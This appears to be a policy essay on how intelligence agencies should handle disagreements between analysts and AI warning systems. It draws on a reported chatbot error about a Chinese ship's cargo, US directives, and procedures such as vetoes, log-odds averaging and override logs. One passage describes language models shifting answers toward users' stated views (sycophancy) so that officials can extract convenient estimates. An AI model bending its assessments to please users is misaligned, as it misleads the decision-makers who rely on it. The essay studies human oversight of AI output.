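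The report came from an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). The analyst had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and produced the conclusion about nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report.

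Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off. Shortly before the boarding, officials looked more closely at the report and found that AI had helped to generate it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They stopped the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

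Accounts differ on who caught the mistake. According to CNN, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), a special operations analyst wrote the report and unnamed officials found the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with catching it, but this looks like a misreading. It is unclear how the officials found the error. They may have followed a rule requiring a source check before a boarding, or one of them may have had a doubt.

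The public accounts mention only two points at which someone could have stopped the report earlier. The analyst could have checked the chatbot's answer against the manifest, and the commanders could have asked for the evidence before they started planning. A supervisor or an editor may have read the report in between, but the accounts don't mention one.

The report's appearance probably helped it advance. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, suggests that the familiar format made a flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers had some reason to trust that format when producing a report took training and several hours with the sources, but someone with a chatbot can now produce one without either. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to give AI models to three million military and civilian personnel,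 so many more people will be able to write something that looks like finished intelligence.

The analyst adopted the chatbot's conclusion, so the two never disagreed, and the commanders received that conclusion as an analyst's assessment. If they had known it came from a chatbot, they would have had an obvious reason to ask a human specialist for a second opinion.

People can make this kind of mistake without a chatbot. In 1993 American officials insisted that another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing much less of the data behind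 it.

The only evidence for the ship case is what four anonymous people told CNN. They agree that the military planned an interception, but only one said that the report "almost started a war". The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026) quotes a Defense Department official who said that the military assesses hundreds of potential threats each day and does not comment on specific intelligence reports.

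IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senior senators demanded investigations. An investigator with access to the records could find out who read the report, in what order, and what made someone look again. Other cases also merit investigation, because CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before. They also said that different parts of the government use different AI tools, with no single standard for verifying their output.

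### What Directive 505 requires

American intelligence agencies have common rules on AI, at least on paper. Intelligence Community Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (ODNI, 2025), makes personnel "responsible and accountable" for any analysis or decision that draws on AI. They must be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" AI findings when appropriate. Agencies must also tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the intelligence they receive.

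Agencies can leave out that notice if operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent it. Those exceptions are broad in intelligence work, where even the existence of a system may be secret. "Substantially influenced" is also hard to apply. If software selects which 50 of 5,000 reports an analyst reads, it may greatly influence the assessment even if it writes none of the text.

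A notice would have been useful in the ship case. Officials had to discover that AI was involved, so the report apparently carried no label, or none that they noticed. But Directive 505 may not have covered the analyst. It applies to the agencies that the National Security Act defines as the intelligence community, and that list does not name combatant commands such as Special Operations Command. The Pentagon may impose similar duties through its own rules.

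The directive also mostly exempts free public AI tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. Ornedo reports that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. It seems unlikely to have been a free public tool, though, because it apparently had access to secret signals intelligence.

In the border example, the minister gets a notice that AI was involved only if the analyst accepts the machine's warning. If the analyst rejects it and writes that no attack is coming, AI has had no influence on the text, so the report is unlabelled and the minister never learns that there was an alarm. The directive allows personnel to reject AI findings, but its policy section doesn't require them to record a rejection or tell anyone about it.

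A December 2024 US standard on citing AI services leaves a similar gap. Citations help readers trace what an analyst used, but analysts don't normally cite sources they decided to ignore.

Audits could fill part of the gap. Directive 505 requires agencies to audit their AI periodically and to have a process for dealing with unexpected or inaccurate output. An auditor could compare the alarms that analysts rejected with what happened next. But agencies audit themselves, and the process for inaccurate output would not catch an accurate alarm that an analyst wrongly dismissed.

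The directive covers thresholds in less detail. Each agency has a chief AI officer who oversees its systems throughout their life, and each agency must have a process for approving an AI system for a particular use. An agency must also give notice, normally at least 30 days ahead, of changes to its AI that could seriously harm another agency's operations. A lower detection rate at the border might qualify. But the notice would go to the intelligence community's chief AI officer, who may share it with counterparts in other agencies, so the analyst who relies on the alarms might not hear of it.

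### Whether Directive 505 still stands

James Clapper signed the current version of Directive 203 in 2015, and it has remained in force under several administrations. Directive 505 has been less settled. It dates from 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to office. The new administration kept it at first, with a technical amendment to reflect the repeal of an earlier order on diversity.

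In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, rescinded NSM-25, President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. It also ordered new policy within 90 days, a deadline that passed by late September. It is unclear whether the new policy has replaced the AI directive, Directive 505. ODNI keeps Directive 505 on an archive website and Directive 203 on its main one. This may mean Directive 505 is out of date, but organisations also archive documents that are still in force.

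Rescinding NSM-25 does not automatically cancel Directive 505, which refers to it but takes its authority from the National Security Act, a provision of the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2023 and a long-standing executive order on intelligence. The directive relies on NSM-25 mainly for restrictions on how agencies may use AI, minimum practices for managing risk, and assessments of each system's impact, and those parts now refer to rules that no longer exist.

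The parts of Directive 505 that matter most in a disagreement don't mention NSM-25, so an agency could still hold analysts accountable, let them reject AI findings and label AI-influenced reports even though that memorandum has been rescinded. If the directive itself is no longer in force, the label would be the greatest loss. Directive 203 would still require analysts to describe their sources and methods, but a sentence about methodology near the end of a report is much easier to miss than a watermark.

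### Does a machine's dissent count?

A rule in Directive 203 might get a rejected machine warning to the minister. Under this rule, "significant differences in analytic judgment" should be fully considered and brought to the attention of customers, the officials who read intelligence. ODNI's example is a difference between two analytic offices or agencies in the intelligence community.

The directive's wording could also cover differences involving machines, because "such as" introduces differences between offices as an example. The directive defines judgements as conclusions based on intelligence information, analysis and assumptions. A language model's draft assessment that country A will attack fits that definition reasonably well, but an alarm that two hundred vehicles are outside their sheds does not, because a detector only identifies what is in an image.

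There is a good argument against counting even the language model's answer as a judgement. The rule exists because another office has its own experts, who can defend their view and will answer for it. If every chatbot's answer counted, any analyst could generate five significant differences in ten minutes, and reports would fill up with them. Under Directive 505, people are accountable for conclusions that draw on AI, which also suggests that a machine's output becomes a judgement only when a person adopts it.

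Other parts of Directive 203 apply whether or not a system's alarm counts as a judgement. They say that analytic products should acknowledge significant contrary information that affects their judgements, and should assess plausible alternatives, particularly when an unlikely event could have a large impact. An analyst who writes that no attack is coming while a system with a good record is raising an alarm surely has contrary information. On this reading, the analyst should mention the alarm, as they would an intercepted message that pointed to an attack.

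This reading is reasonable, but it has two limits. The rules mostly use "should" rather than "must", and they let the analyst and reviewers decide what is significant. More importantly, they apply only to analytic products. If the analyst dismisses the alarm and writes nothing about country A that day, there is no product in which to mention it.

The directive's quality checks have the same gap. Each agency must evaluate its products against the analytic standards, and ODNI runs a wider programme that reports its findings to Congress. These reviews cover what agencies wrote and are not required to examine warnings that never became a report.

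### Taking a complaint to the ombuds

Analysts who think someone has suppressed or distorted a warning can complain. Every American intelligence agency must name a person or office to deal with analysts' concerns about the analytic standards. If that fails, or if an analyst doesn't trust the agency to keep the complaint confidential, the analyst can go to the Analytic Ombuds at ODNI. The ombuds is a senior official who reports to an ODNI deputy director but works independently and may hold no other post there.

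The ombuds can counsel analysts, arbitrate, make recommendations and open inquiries into bias or politicisation. Conversations are confidential, except in cases such as serious misconduct or breaches of the law. Directive 203 does not give the ombuds the power to order an agency to publish a warning. This route would also be of little use to an analyst who thinks an attack may begin within days. It is better suited to patterns, such as a manager removing the machine's estimate from every draft for six months.

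The ombuds also relies on someone who knows about a problem and is willing to complain. An analyst might complain if a reviewer cut a machine warning that the analyst believed. But if the analyst dismissed the warning, nobody else may know it existed. Engineers might notice that real attacks kept following dismissed alarms, but Directive 203 makes the ombuds available to analysts and doesn't mention engineers.

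### Footnotes in Washington, consensus in London

The United States has long allowed an agency that disagrees with a joint National Intelligence Estimate to have its view printed in the document, traditionally as a footnote.

The best-known modern example is the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons. Most agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the evidence did not make a compelling case. The Energy Department, which had centrifuge experts, thought the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were probably not for enriching uranium. After the invasion, inspectors found no active nuclear programme.

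The dissenters were right, and readers of the secret estimate could see their views, so in that sense the custom worked. But it did not stop the war, and readers of the public version learned only that "some" specialists disagreed about the tubes, not which agencies they worked for. Shortening a document can weaken a dissent recorded in the original.

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which brings together the heads of the intelligence agencies and senior officials from other departments, generally tries to agree on one text before an assessment goes to ministers. This gives busy ministers a clear answer, but agreed wording such as "a realistic possibility" can hide a division between people who think an attack is coming and people who don't.

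In September 2002, specialists in Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff objected that the government's dossier on Iraq was too certain. Their managers told them that other intelligence resolved their objection, but that the specialists were not cleared to see it. Lord Butler's official review in 2004 found that someone should have arranged for them to see it. By then the Secret Intelligence Service had withdrawn that intelligence as unreliable.

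An analyst who objects to a machine warning could easily be told that the model has processed files the analyst is not allowed to open. That might be true, and might be a good reason to trust the machine. But the agency can't use those files to settle the disagreement until someone with the right expertise is able to read them.

A machine's estimate can't enter either system on its own, even if the machine has a good record. In Washington an agency would have to adopt the estimate as its own before it could appear as a dissent, and in London someone would have to argue for it while the committee's text was still in draft. Individual analysts are in much the same position, since a lone CIA analyst who disagrees with the agency's view doesn't get a footnote either. Joint estimates also normally take weeks or months, which is too slow for most alarms.

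In a British assessment, the simplest solution would be to treat the machine's estimate as a source and describe it in the text, as the invented paragraph about country A does. The committee could then keep its single agreed judgement, and the minister would still learn that a model produced a higher figure.

### Can officials lean on a machine?

Software might seem to offer some protection from political pressure. An analyst who warns of a war that the president has promised will not happen may lose a promotion. Knowing this, the analyst may soften the judgement before anyone asks, which is particularly hard to spot. Career pressure does not affect a vehicle detector, so it will raise the same alarm whoever is in office.

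However, somebody chooses the software and its settings. In the earlier example, engineers could raise the threshold until the border system caught only half of the attacks, which would cut its alarms from about four a year to one every four years. Nobody would have to threaten an analyst or change a report. Directive 203 prohibits shaping analytic assessments for a particular agenda or policy, but a threshold is not an assessment. Directive 505 mainly covers unintended bias, and this bias would be deliberate.

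Officials can have legitimate reasons to want fewer alarms. How many false alarms to accept for each attack detected depends partly on how much harm false alarms and missed attacks do, and ministers are entitled to a view on that. A minister who doesn't want to hear about risks below 5 per cent has made a policy decision, though perhaps a bad one. But if the minister has engineers adjust the model until a 5 per cent risk comes out as 2 per cent, that falsifies the estimate, even though outsiders would see only fewer warnings in both cases.

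Officials can also influence an estimate by redefining what it measures. In 1967 American commanders in Vietnam wanted part-time militia left out of the official count of enemy forces, and after a long dispute with CIA analysts they got their way. The lower total made the war effort look more successful, but it didn't reflect any reduction in enemy forces. Officials could do the same with a conflict model by counting only a full invasion as an attack, which would lower the predicted probability of attack even if shelling continued.

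A language model offers more opportunities because its answers vary. Suppose a model answers "attack likely" in 80 per cent of runs and "attack unlikely" in the rest. An aide who runs the question five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one "unlikely", and can put that answer in the minister's folder. The aide could also try several models, or mention in the question that the minister expects no war. Language models tend to adjust their answers towards the views users express, a weakness researchers call sycophancy, so they may be easier to influence than a stubborn analyst.

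When an analyst and a machine disagree, an official determined to pursue a policy can quote whichever estimate supports it and describe the choice as trust in experts or in technology. This is harder if the official has to receive both estimates in the same document and other people have copies.

Software gives investigators a chance to detect pressure afterwards. They can rerun a detector on last March's images with the old threshold and the new one, and count the alarms that disappeared. They have no equivalent way to test what an analyst would have concluded without a phone call from the minister's office. To make this check possible, the agency has to keep the images, the software version, every change to its settings and the scores that fell below the threshold. For a language model, it also has to keep the exact question and all the answers, including those that nobody sent to the minister.

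## Procedures for settling a disagreement

An agency that records both views still needs a rule, agreed before a warning arrives, for what happens when the machine and the analyst disagree. Without one, whoever handles the warning first decides by default, and that is usually the analyst. An agency can choose from at least five procedures and use different ones for different actions. No published trial appears to have compared them in an intelligence office, so the case for each rests on arithmetic and on evidence from other fields.

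### Letting the analyst veto the alarm

Under a veto, the software sends its alarm only to the analyst responsible for the country, who reviews the evidence and either passes the alarm on or stops it. This is close to the CIA's public position. According to *CIA Moves to Embed AI Across Intelligence Workflows*, the agency's planned AI "co-workers" will leave final judgement to human officers. Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's chief AI officer, said that when people and AI work together, a person has to take on the risk (GovCIO's *CIA’s Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says*).

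Officials can question a named analyst afterwards, and the analyst may have decisive information that the software lacks. But the analyst can also reject a real warning by mistake, without anyone more senior learning of it. In the border example, the analyst would reject 899 of the 999 false alarms, along with 18 of the 90 real warnings.

### Sending the alarm up automatically

The agency can instead agree on a threshold with the officer who controls a particular precaution. Every alarm above the threshold goes straight to that officer, and the analyst gets a copy at the same time. The analyst can add a comment but can't hold the alarm back.

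*Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare Part 2*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, supports this kind of division of labour. It proposes giving AI the functions that depend on speed, under human direction, while people keep judgement and accountability. AI would then pass on an alarm, and people would decide what it means, which often doesn't depend on speed.

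Whether automatic escalation beats a veto depends largely on how much the precaution costs. The table compares the two in the border example over 100,000 days, assuming that the officer acts on every alarm that reaches them and that the precaution averts 100 million in losses per attack.

| Procedure | Times the officer acts | Attacks covered | Net benefit if acting costs 1 million | Net benefit if acting costs 25 million |
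|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic escalation | 1,089 | 90 | 7.9 billion | −18.2 billion |
| Analyst may veto | 172 | 72 | 7.0 billion | 2.9 billion |

Automatic escalation is better for the cheap alert, and the veto is far better for an expensive measure such as moving reserves. But the veto's advantage depends on the analyst and the software making independent errors. If they rely on the same images, as in the earlier example of double counting, the expensive measure loses about 9 billion even with the veto.

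An enemy can also exploit a fixed threshold. Country A could drive two hundred trucks out of their sheds every Monday, which would cost country B another 1 million each time and teach its crews to ignore the alert. An analyst would soon notice the pattern. The agency could require a review after, say, three false alarms in a month, but an enemy might also arrange a run of false alarms before a real attack.

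### Showing the official both views

An agency can report both views to the official, so that nobody at a lower level has to choose between them. The analyst and the people who run the model first agree on which event and period their estimates cover. They then give the official both estimates, each side's track record, and the main reason the estimates differ, as in the invented report on country A's ammunition.

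Reporting both estimates suits decisions that depend on values as much as on evidence. A minister should decide how much risk of war a country accepts, but one who sees only an estimate of 5 per cent can't know that 30 per cent was a reasonable alternative. Reporting both also makes it harder for a manager to quietly remove an unwelcome estimate.

However, the official may pick whichever number is convenient, or treat the two estimates as equally good when one side has a much better record. Presentation can also influence the choice. An opinion essay in the national security publication The Cipher Brief warns that high-quality visuals can convey more certainty than the underlying intelligence supports. A model's estimate on an animated map would probably impress the official more than an analyst's estimate in a paragraph, so both should appear in the same format.

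Side-by-side reporting also takes time from people who have very little to spare. It's reasonable for a few important questions a month but unworkable for every disputed vehicle count.

### Combining the estimates by formula

Suppose a model puts the chance of an attack at 30 per cent and the analyst puts it at 5 per cent. A plain average gives 17.5 per cent. Plain averages respond poorly to low estimates because they can never fall below half of the higher estimate. If the analyst learns something reassuring and lowers the estimate to 0.5 per cent, the average falls only to about 15 per cent.

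Averaging the log-odds avoids this. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). If w is the machine's weight, a number between 0 and 1, the formula is:

combined log-odds = w × (machine's log-odds) + (1 − w) × (analyst's log-odds)

With equal weights, the steps are:

1. The machine's 30 per cent is odds of 3 to 7, or 0.429, and its logarithm is −0.85.
2. The analyst's 5 per cent is odds of 1 to 19, or 0.053, and its logarithm is −2.94.
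3. The average of the two logarithms is −1.90.
4. Converting back gives odds of 0.150, which is a probability of 0.150 ÷ 1.150, or about 13 per cent.

If the analyst now drops to 0.5 per cent, the combined figure falls to about 4 per cent.

A formula treats every case alike, so an official can't change its result in one awkward case without changing the rule for all of them. It also spares people from adjusting their own judgement to a machine's answer, which they often do badly.

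The method has a serious weakness with extreme estimates. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an analyst who enters 0 per cent makes the combined figure zero whatever the machine's estimate, which amounts to a veto. The agency therefore needs to set a minimum entry, and the level it chooses can change the result substantially. If the machine's estimate is 30 per cent, an analyst's entry of 0.1 per cent gives a combined figure of 2 per cent, while an entry of 0.001 per cent gives 0.2 per cent.

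Averaging can also be the wrong calculation. In the border example, the chance of attack is 8.3 per cent given an alarm alone and 0.8 per cent given the analyst's warning alone. If their errors are independent, each adds to the evidence and the chance given both is 42 per cent, but averaging their log-odds gives 2.6 per cent. Averaging is safest when both estimates are based on much the same evidence, weighted differently.

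The agency should also check whether the analyst's 5 per cent merely repeats the base rate, as it may if one in twenty of country A's past build-ups ended in an attack. If it does, the analyst has added no information, and a well-calibrated model's 30 per cent is a better estimate than 13.

### Setting the weights from past scores

Equal weights make sense only if neither side is known to be better. Otherwise the agency can use past Brier scores, for example by making each side's weight proportional to 1 divided by its score. If the analyst has averaged 0.10 on comparable questions and the machine 0.15, the analyst gets 60 per cent of the weight, and the combined estimate becomes 11 per cent instead of the 13 per cent that equal weights give. An agency with hundreds of cases could have a statistician work out which weights would have given the best past forecasts, then test them on cases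 not used to choose them.

Few warning offices have hundreds of cases, and when there are only a few, a single case can change the weights sharply. Suppose that in each of ten past build-ups the machine put the chance of attack at 30 per cent and the analyst put it at 5 per cent. If none ended in an attack, the machine's score is 0.09 and the analyst's is 0.0025, so the analyst gets 97 per cent of the weight and the combined estimate is 5 per cent. If one of the ten ended in an attack, the analyst's weight drops to 58 per cent and the combined estimate rises to 11 per cent.

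A single attack has doubled the estimate, and the absence of an attack could easily be luck. Even if each build-up had a 13 per cent chance of leading to an attack, ten in a row would pass without one about a quarter of the time.

A cautious agency would start with equal weights and adjust them slowly. It could, for instance, multiply the change the scores suggest by n ÷ (n + 40), where n is the number of scored cases. After ten quiet build-ups, the analyst's weight would be 59 per cent instead of 97. The choice of 40 is a judgement call. A larger number would make the weights more stable but slower to reflect a real difference in skill.

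Allies could also pool their results. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a joint report by the American SCSP and the Australian ASPI, suggests that the two countries exchange findings from their AI testing. That would help most in assessing the machine's track record, since both countries might use the same model but would have different analysts.

For now, formulas suit frequent questions with quick answers, such as whether an object in an image is a launcher. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* describes imagery, intercepted signals and open sources as data-rich and measurable. It describes analytic tradecraft, the methods analysts use to reach and test judgements, as harder to accelerate. An agency would probably find enough scored cases more easily in the first three areas than in tradecraft.

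### Giving a third party a deadline

A reviewer with no estimate to defend can sometimes find out quickly why the other two disagree. The procedure might work like this:

1. The duty officer works out the last moment at which a precaution would still help, and sets the deadline before it.
2. The analyst and the model's operators hand over their evidence as well as their conclusions.
3. The reviewer checks that both estimates refer to the same event, then looks for a malfunction, and only then considers what country A intends.
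4. At the deadline, the reviewer decides or sends both views up. If neither happens, a default that officials chose in advance takes effect.

The reviewer looks for a malfunction early because people seem better at catching faulty machines than at improving on working ones. The reviewer also needs clearance for everything the model and the analyst used.

The default, which is what happens to an alert if nobody reaches a decision, is the most important part of the procedure and the easiest to abuse. An office that prefers the default can get it by delaying the decision, whether the default is to escalate the alert or to do nothing.

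A reviewer may also be less independent than they appear on the organisation chart. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which people who rely on shared models lose the diversity of views that lets them notice what those models miss. If the reviewer asks the same language model for a summary of the case, the review in effect counts the machine's output twice. The reviewer should read the original reports first.

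Workload limits how many disagreements an office can review. An office watching 1,000 sites with software and analysts like those in the border example would have about nine alarms a day that analysts dismissed. A few reviewers could handle these at two hours each. But there would also be about 99 cases a day in which an analyst was worried and the software raised no alarm, and reviewing those would take 25 people. The office would have to review only disagreements that affect a decision, where one estimate is high enough to justify some precaution and the other isn't.

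### Recording judgements and overrides

All five procedures work better with a record of how often the analyst and the machine have each been right. The analyst enters a probability and a main reason before seeing the machine's output, so that the output can't influence the entry. This order keeps the record reliable even though experiments on judging first have had mixed results. The system timestamps the entry and then reveals the output. The analyst can revise the estimate in a separate field.

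The agency can later score the first estimates, the machine's estimates and the revised estimates. If the revised estimates are worse than the first ones, seeing the machine's estimates is doing harm. If they are worse than the formula's estimates would have been, the agency should consider using the formula.

In The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, practitioners building AI-based intelligence teams describe a similar system. They store each judgement with its sources, leave it unrevised, and score it once the outcome is known. They say this will let a team trace an error to a particular judgement, but they don't promise that it will make analysts more accurate, and they acknowledge that they have yet to show results over a long period. They overstate the novelty when they describe accuracy as measurable "for the first time in history", because the Canadian office was putting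 numbers on its forecasts in 2005 without AI.

An override log records why an analyst rejected each alarm. It should also cover accepted alarms, so that neither accepting nor rejecting is the easier choice. Each entry should include the software version, the machine's exact output, and the analyst's reason in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with the case to check it.

Waiting for attacks is a poor way to score these entries, because at the border an attack would follow a dismissed alarm only about once in fifteen years.

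The log would be more useful if each override included a prediction that can soon be checked. An analyst who dismisses the alarm because of the September exercise could write that the vehicles will be back in their sheds by the 20th. If they are still outside on the 25th, the exercise no longer explains their presence, and someone should look at the alarm again even though no attack has come.

### Inserting known cases

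The agency can create more scored cases. A test team takes images from before a real attack, changes the identifying details and puts them into an analyst's queue with an alarm. It does the same with images that triggered false alarms from the software. The results show how often the analyst dismisses true warnings and how often the analyst accepts false ones.

Ten such tests are too few to measure an analyst's accuracy precisely. An analyst who handles eight of ten correctly could have a true success rate from about 44 to 97 per cent. If the analyst handles 40 of 50 correctly, the range narrows to about 66 to 90 per cent.

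Real warnings are rare, so if the team tests more often by inserting a true case every week, analysts will learn to expect them and accept alarms more readily. They would then do better on the tests than on a normal day. Analysts may also learn to recognise the inserted cases. Each inserted case also needs a marker that prevents it from being sent outside the agency, since test data in the live system caused the American missile alarm of November 1979.

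### Tracing the machine's evidence

When a language model produces a warning, someone has to trace its claims to the original reports. McMahon, a senior US intelligence analyst, worked out what this would require in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024), a paper written at Harvard's Belfer Center. The paper tests the idea of AI tools against two of the nine American tradecraft standards, those on separating facts from judgements and on considering alternatives.

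A tool would have to cite its source documents, so that an analyst could recreate the finding, and mark any words quoted from them. It would also have to separate facts from characterisation. McMahon gives the example of a surveillance report that a suspected spy drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and then pulled over. Saying in a summary that the suspect drove "evasively" is already a conclusion. The tool should list the actions first, then add that they may indicate counter-surveillance, citing a source for that interpretation. If a later report shows that somebody else was driving, the tool should change its assessment.

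The tool would have to explain why each alternative was less persuasive than the main judgement. McMahon thinks AI tools may well be able to do all this, but the paper reports no trial of such a tool.

Citations are necessary, but they can make an answer look better supported than it is. Five cited reports may all repeat one human source, in which case the model has one piece of evidence. A citation also doesn't prove that the report influenced the answer. *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues more generally that a model's account of its own reasoning is not a reliable record of how it reached its conclusion. An analyst can partly test a report's influence by removing it and running the question several more times. If the estimate stays at 30 per cent, the report probably mattered less than the model's text suggested.

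### What practitioners propose

Almost all intelligence professionals who write about disagreements between analysts and AI warnings want people to keep the final decision. They differ on how much should happen before that decision, and how quickly.

Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025), in *Emergent Intelligence*, an article in the CIA's journal, go furthest towards having officers and AI work together. They argue that the traditional intelligence cycle is too slow for the volume of data and the speed of events, and they propose three phases of change. In the first, AI automates routine work and officers verify its output. In the second, AI becomes an active collaborator. In the third, it becomes a strategic partner that monitors events and helps to design influence operations, while people concentrate on oversight, ethics and final decisions. Teams of officers and AI systems could act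 within their mission without referring each decision to superiors. They acknowledge that this depends heavily on technical advances that haven't happened, and call for research to start now.

This is clearly attractive when an alarm will be out of date in an hour. But the article gives no procedure for settling a disagreement between an officer and an AI system within one of these teams. If the team doesn't refer decisions upwards, the officer can in practice veto the system's warning without anyone outside the team knowing. Checking predictions against outcomes would also get harder, because Grunspan and colleagues want the same teams to shape what adversaries do. A team that predicts an attack and then helps to prevent it can't easily show that its prediction was right.

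The same journal returned to these subjects in September 2026 with *AI and Expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin. *AI and Expertise* starts from a definition of intelligence as decision-makers delegating their "senses and sense-making". On that definition, it seems fair that decision-makers should at least know which kinds of disagreement they will never hear about.

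In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, former CIA senior analyst Schlickenmaier fears that the intelligence community could become obsolete. The paper introduces six forms of software-defined intelligence, with investments and policy changes to support it. Schlickenmaier's earlier *Agile Analysis* proposed producing intelligence in teams that include data engineers and software developers. Such a team would have someone on hand to check a suspicious alarm.

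*Judgment Under Tempo*, by Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, starts from the concern that platforms which reward speed and readability can gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain, and that the damage rarely shows up as immediate error. If that is right, an override log might look healthy for years while analysts' judgement declined. Analysts' independent first estimates could give an earlier sign, if they moved steadily closer to the machine's without becoming more accurate.

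McMahon proposes a more cautious change, a short addition to the analytic standards in Directive 203. It would require analysts who use generative AI to "rely on their own, independent judgment", and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. This requirement fits well with recording a judgement first but poorly with combining estimates by formula, because an analyst who believes the probability is 5 per cent can't honestly sign an assessment that puts it at 13 per cent. The agency could avoid this problem by publishing the combined figure separately, under its own label.

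McMahon also wants a permanent working group on AI and the standards, and a "pre-mortem", an exercise in which people imagine a failure before it happens. One committee would write scenarios in which analysts use an AI tool during a crisis, and a second would work out how the tool could contribute to an intelligence failure. An agency could use the same exercise to test its chosen procedure and check, for example, whether it specifies who decides in the middle of the night.

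The essay in The Cipher Brief calls for more detailed disclosure of the data that went into the AI system, the prompt trace, and the reasons for choosing that model. It also calls for common standards for using AI to test competing hypotheses, a job that used to take analysts a great deal of time. The essay criticises tradecraft that turns into a bureaucratic performance with little connection to the mission. The calls for disclosure and the criticism of bureaucracy are both sound, but more disclosure can add to the bureaucracy. Analysts would fill in a log with thirty compulsory fields carelessly, so the agency should drop any field that nobody uses in a later review.

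### An alarm with nine minutes to spare

At four in the morning, radar software at one of country B's border posts reports twelve attack drones nine minutes away, but the duty analyst thinks they are geese.

The soldiers need three minutes to reach a shelter. Sending them there disrupts their sleep, but they can come straight back out, whereas a missed attack could kill dozens of them. The siren should therefore sound automatically, without waiting for the analyst, who can cancel the alarm while people are still running. Combining the two estimates with a formula wouldn't change the decision. If the software's estimate is 20 per cent and the analyst's is 1 per cent, the combined figure is 5 per cent, and any of the three is high enough to justify a siren.

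Shooting at the objects, however, should require a person's approval, because one of them could be a civilian aircraft and a hit cannot be undone. If the crew must fire at least two minutes before the drones arrive, a second officer has up to seven minutes to check a camera or another kind of sensor. This third-party review works only if the officer is already on shift.

Striking the launch site inside country A could start a war, so the decision belongs to a senior official who has seen both the analysts' judgement and the AI output. This holds even though the launchers may move if country B waits.

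War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition* argues that analytic standards rest on principles of critical thinking that apply in any environment. It calls the belief that careful methods are impossible at this pace a misconception that holds back US Army intelligence. Nobody will write up alternative hypotheses in nine minutes, but the post can prepare a short checklist beforehand. One item could be whether the object is flying in a straight line at 180 kilometres an hour, which geese don't usually do.

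### A question with seven weeks to spare

On 14 September, a model gives a 30 per cent chance that country A will invade next April or May. The analyst's estimate is 5 per cent, and the equally weighted formula gives 13 per cent.

The minister is considering three measures. Each is worth taking if the probability of the threat is at least the measure's cost divided by the loss it would avert. That threshold is 4 per cent for buying extra ammunition, which all the estimates justify, and 40 per cent for calling up reserves, which none of them do. Only the decision to lease air-defence batteries, with a threshold of 15 per cent, depends on which estimate the minister uses. The model's estimate is high enough to justify the lease, but the analyst's estimate and the combined figure are not. A plain average would have been 17.5 per cent, enough to justify the lease, so the decision also depends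 on how the estimates are combined.

A review, followed by a report that gives the minister both views and the combined figure, is better than a veto or automatic escalation. A veto would let one analyst settle the question alone, and automatic escalation would save time, but the extra speed isn't needed here. The reviewer can check how many of the model's past cases involved country A and ask for new reporting on whatever the analyst's estimate depends on most.

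Slow-moving questions also have deadlines, although they are easier to miss. If the batteries take five months to arrive and have to be ready by 1 April, the minister must order them by 1 November. A thorough review that ends at Christmas would be too late to inform the order. If the supplier allows cancellation for a small fee, the minister could place the order now and let the review continue.

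A change in the stakes can change the decision even if the model's and the analyst's estimates of how likely an invasion is stay the same. Suppose the reviewer learns that invaders would aim for the capital instead of a border province, and that the batteries would therefore avert twice the loss. The probability of invasion needed to justify the lease falls from 15 per cent to 7.5. The combined estimate of 13 per cent is now high enough to support the lease.
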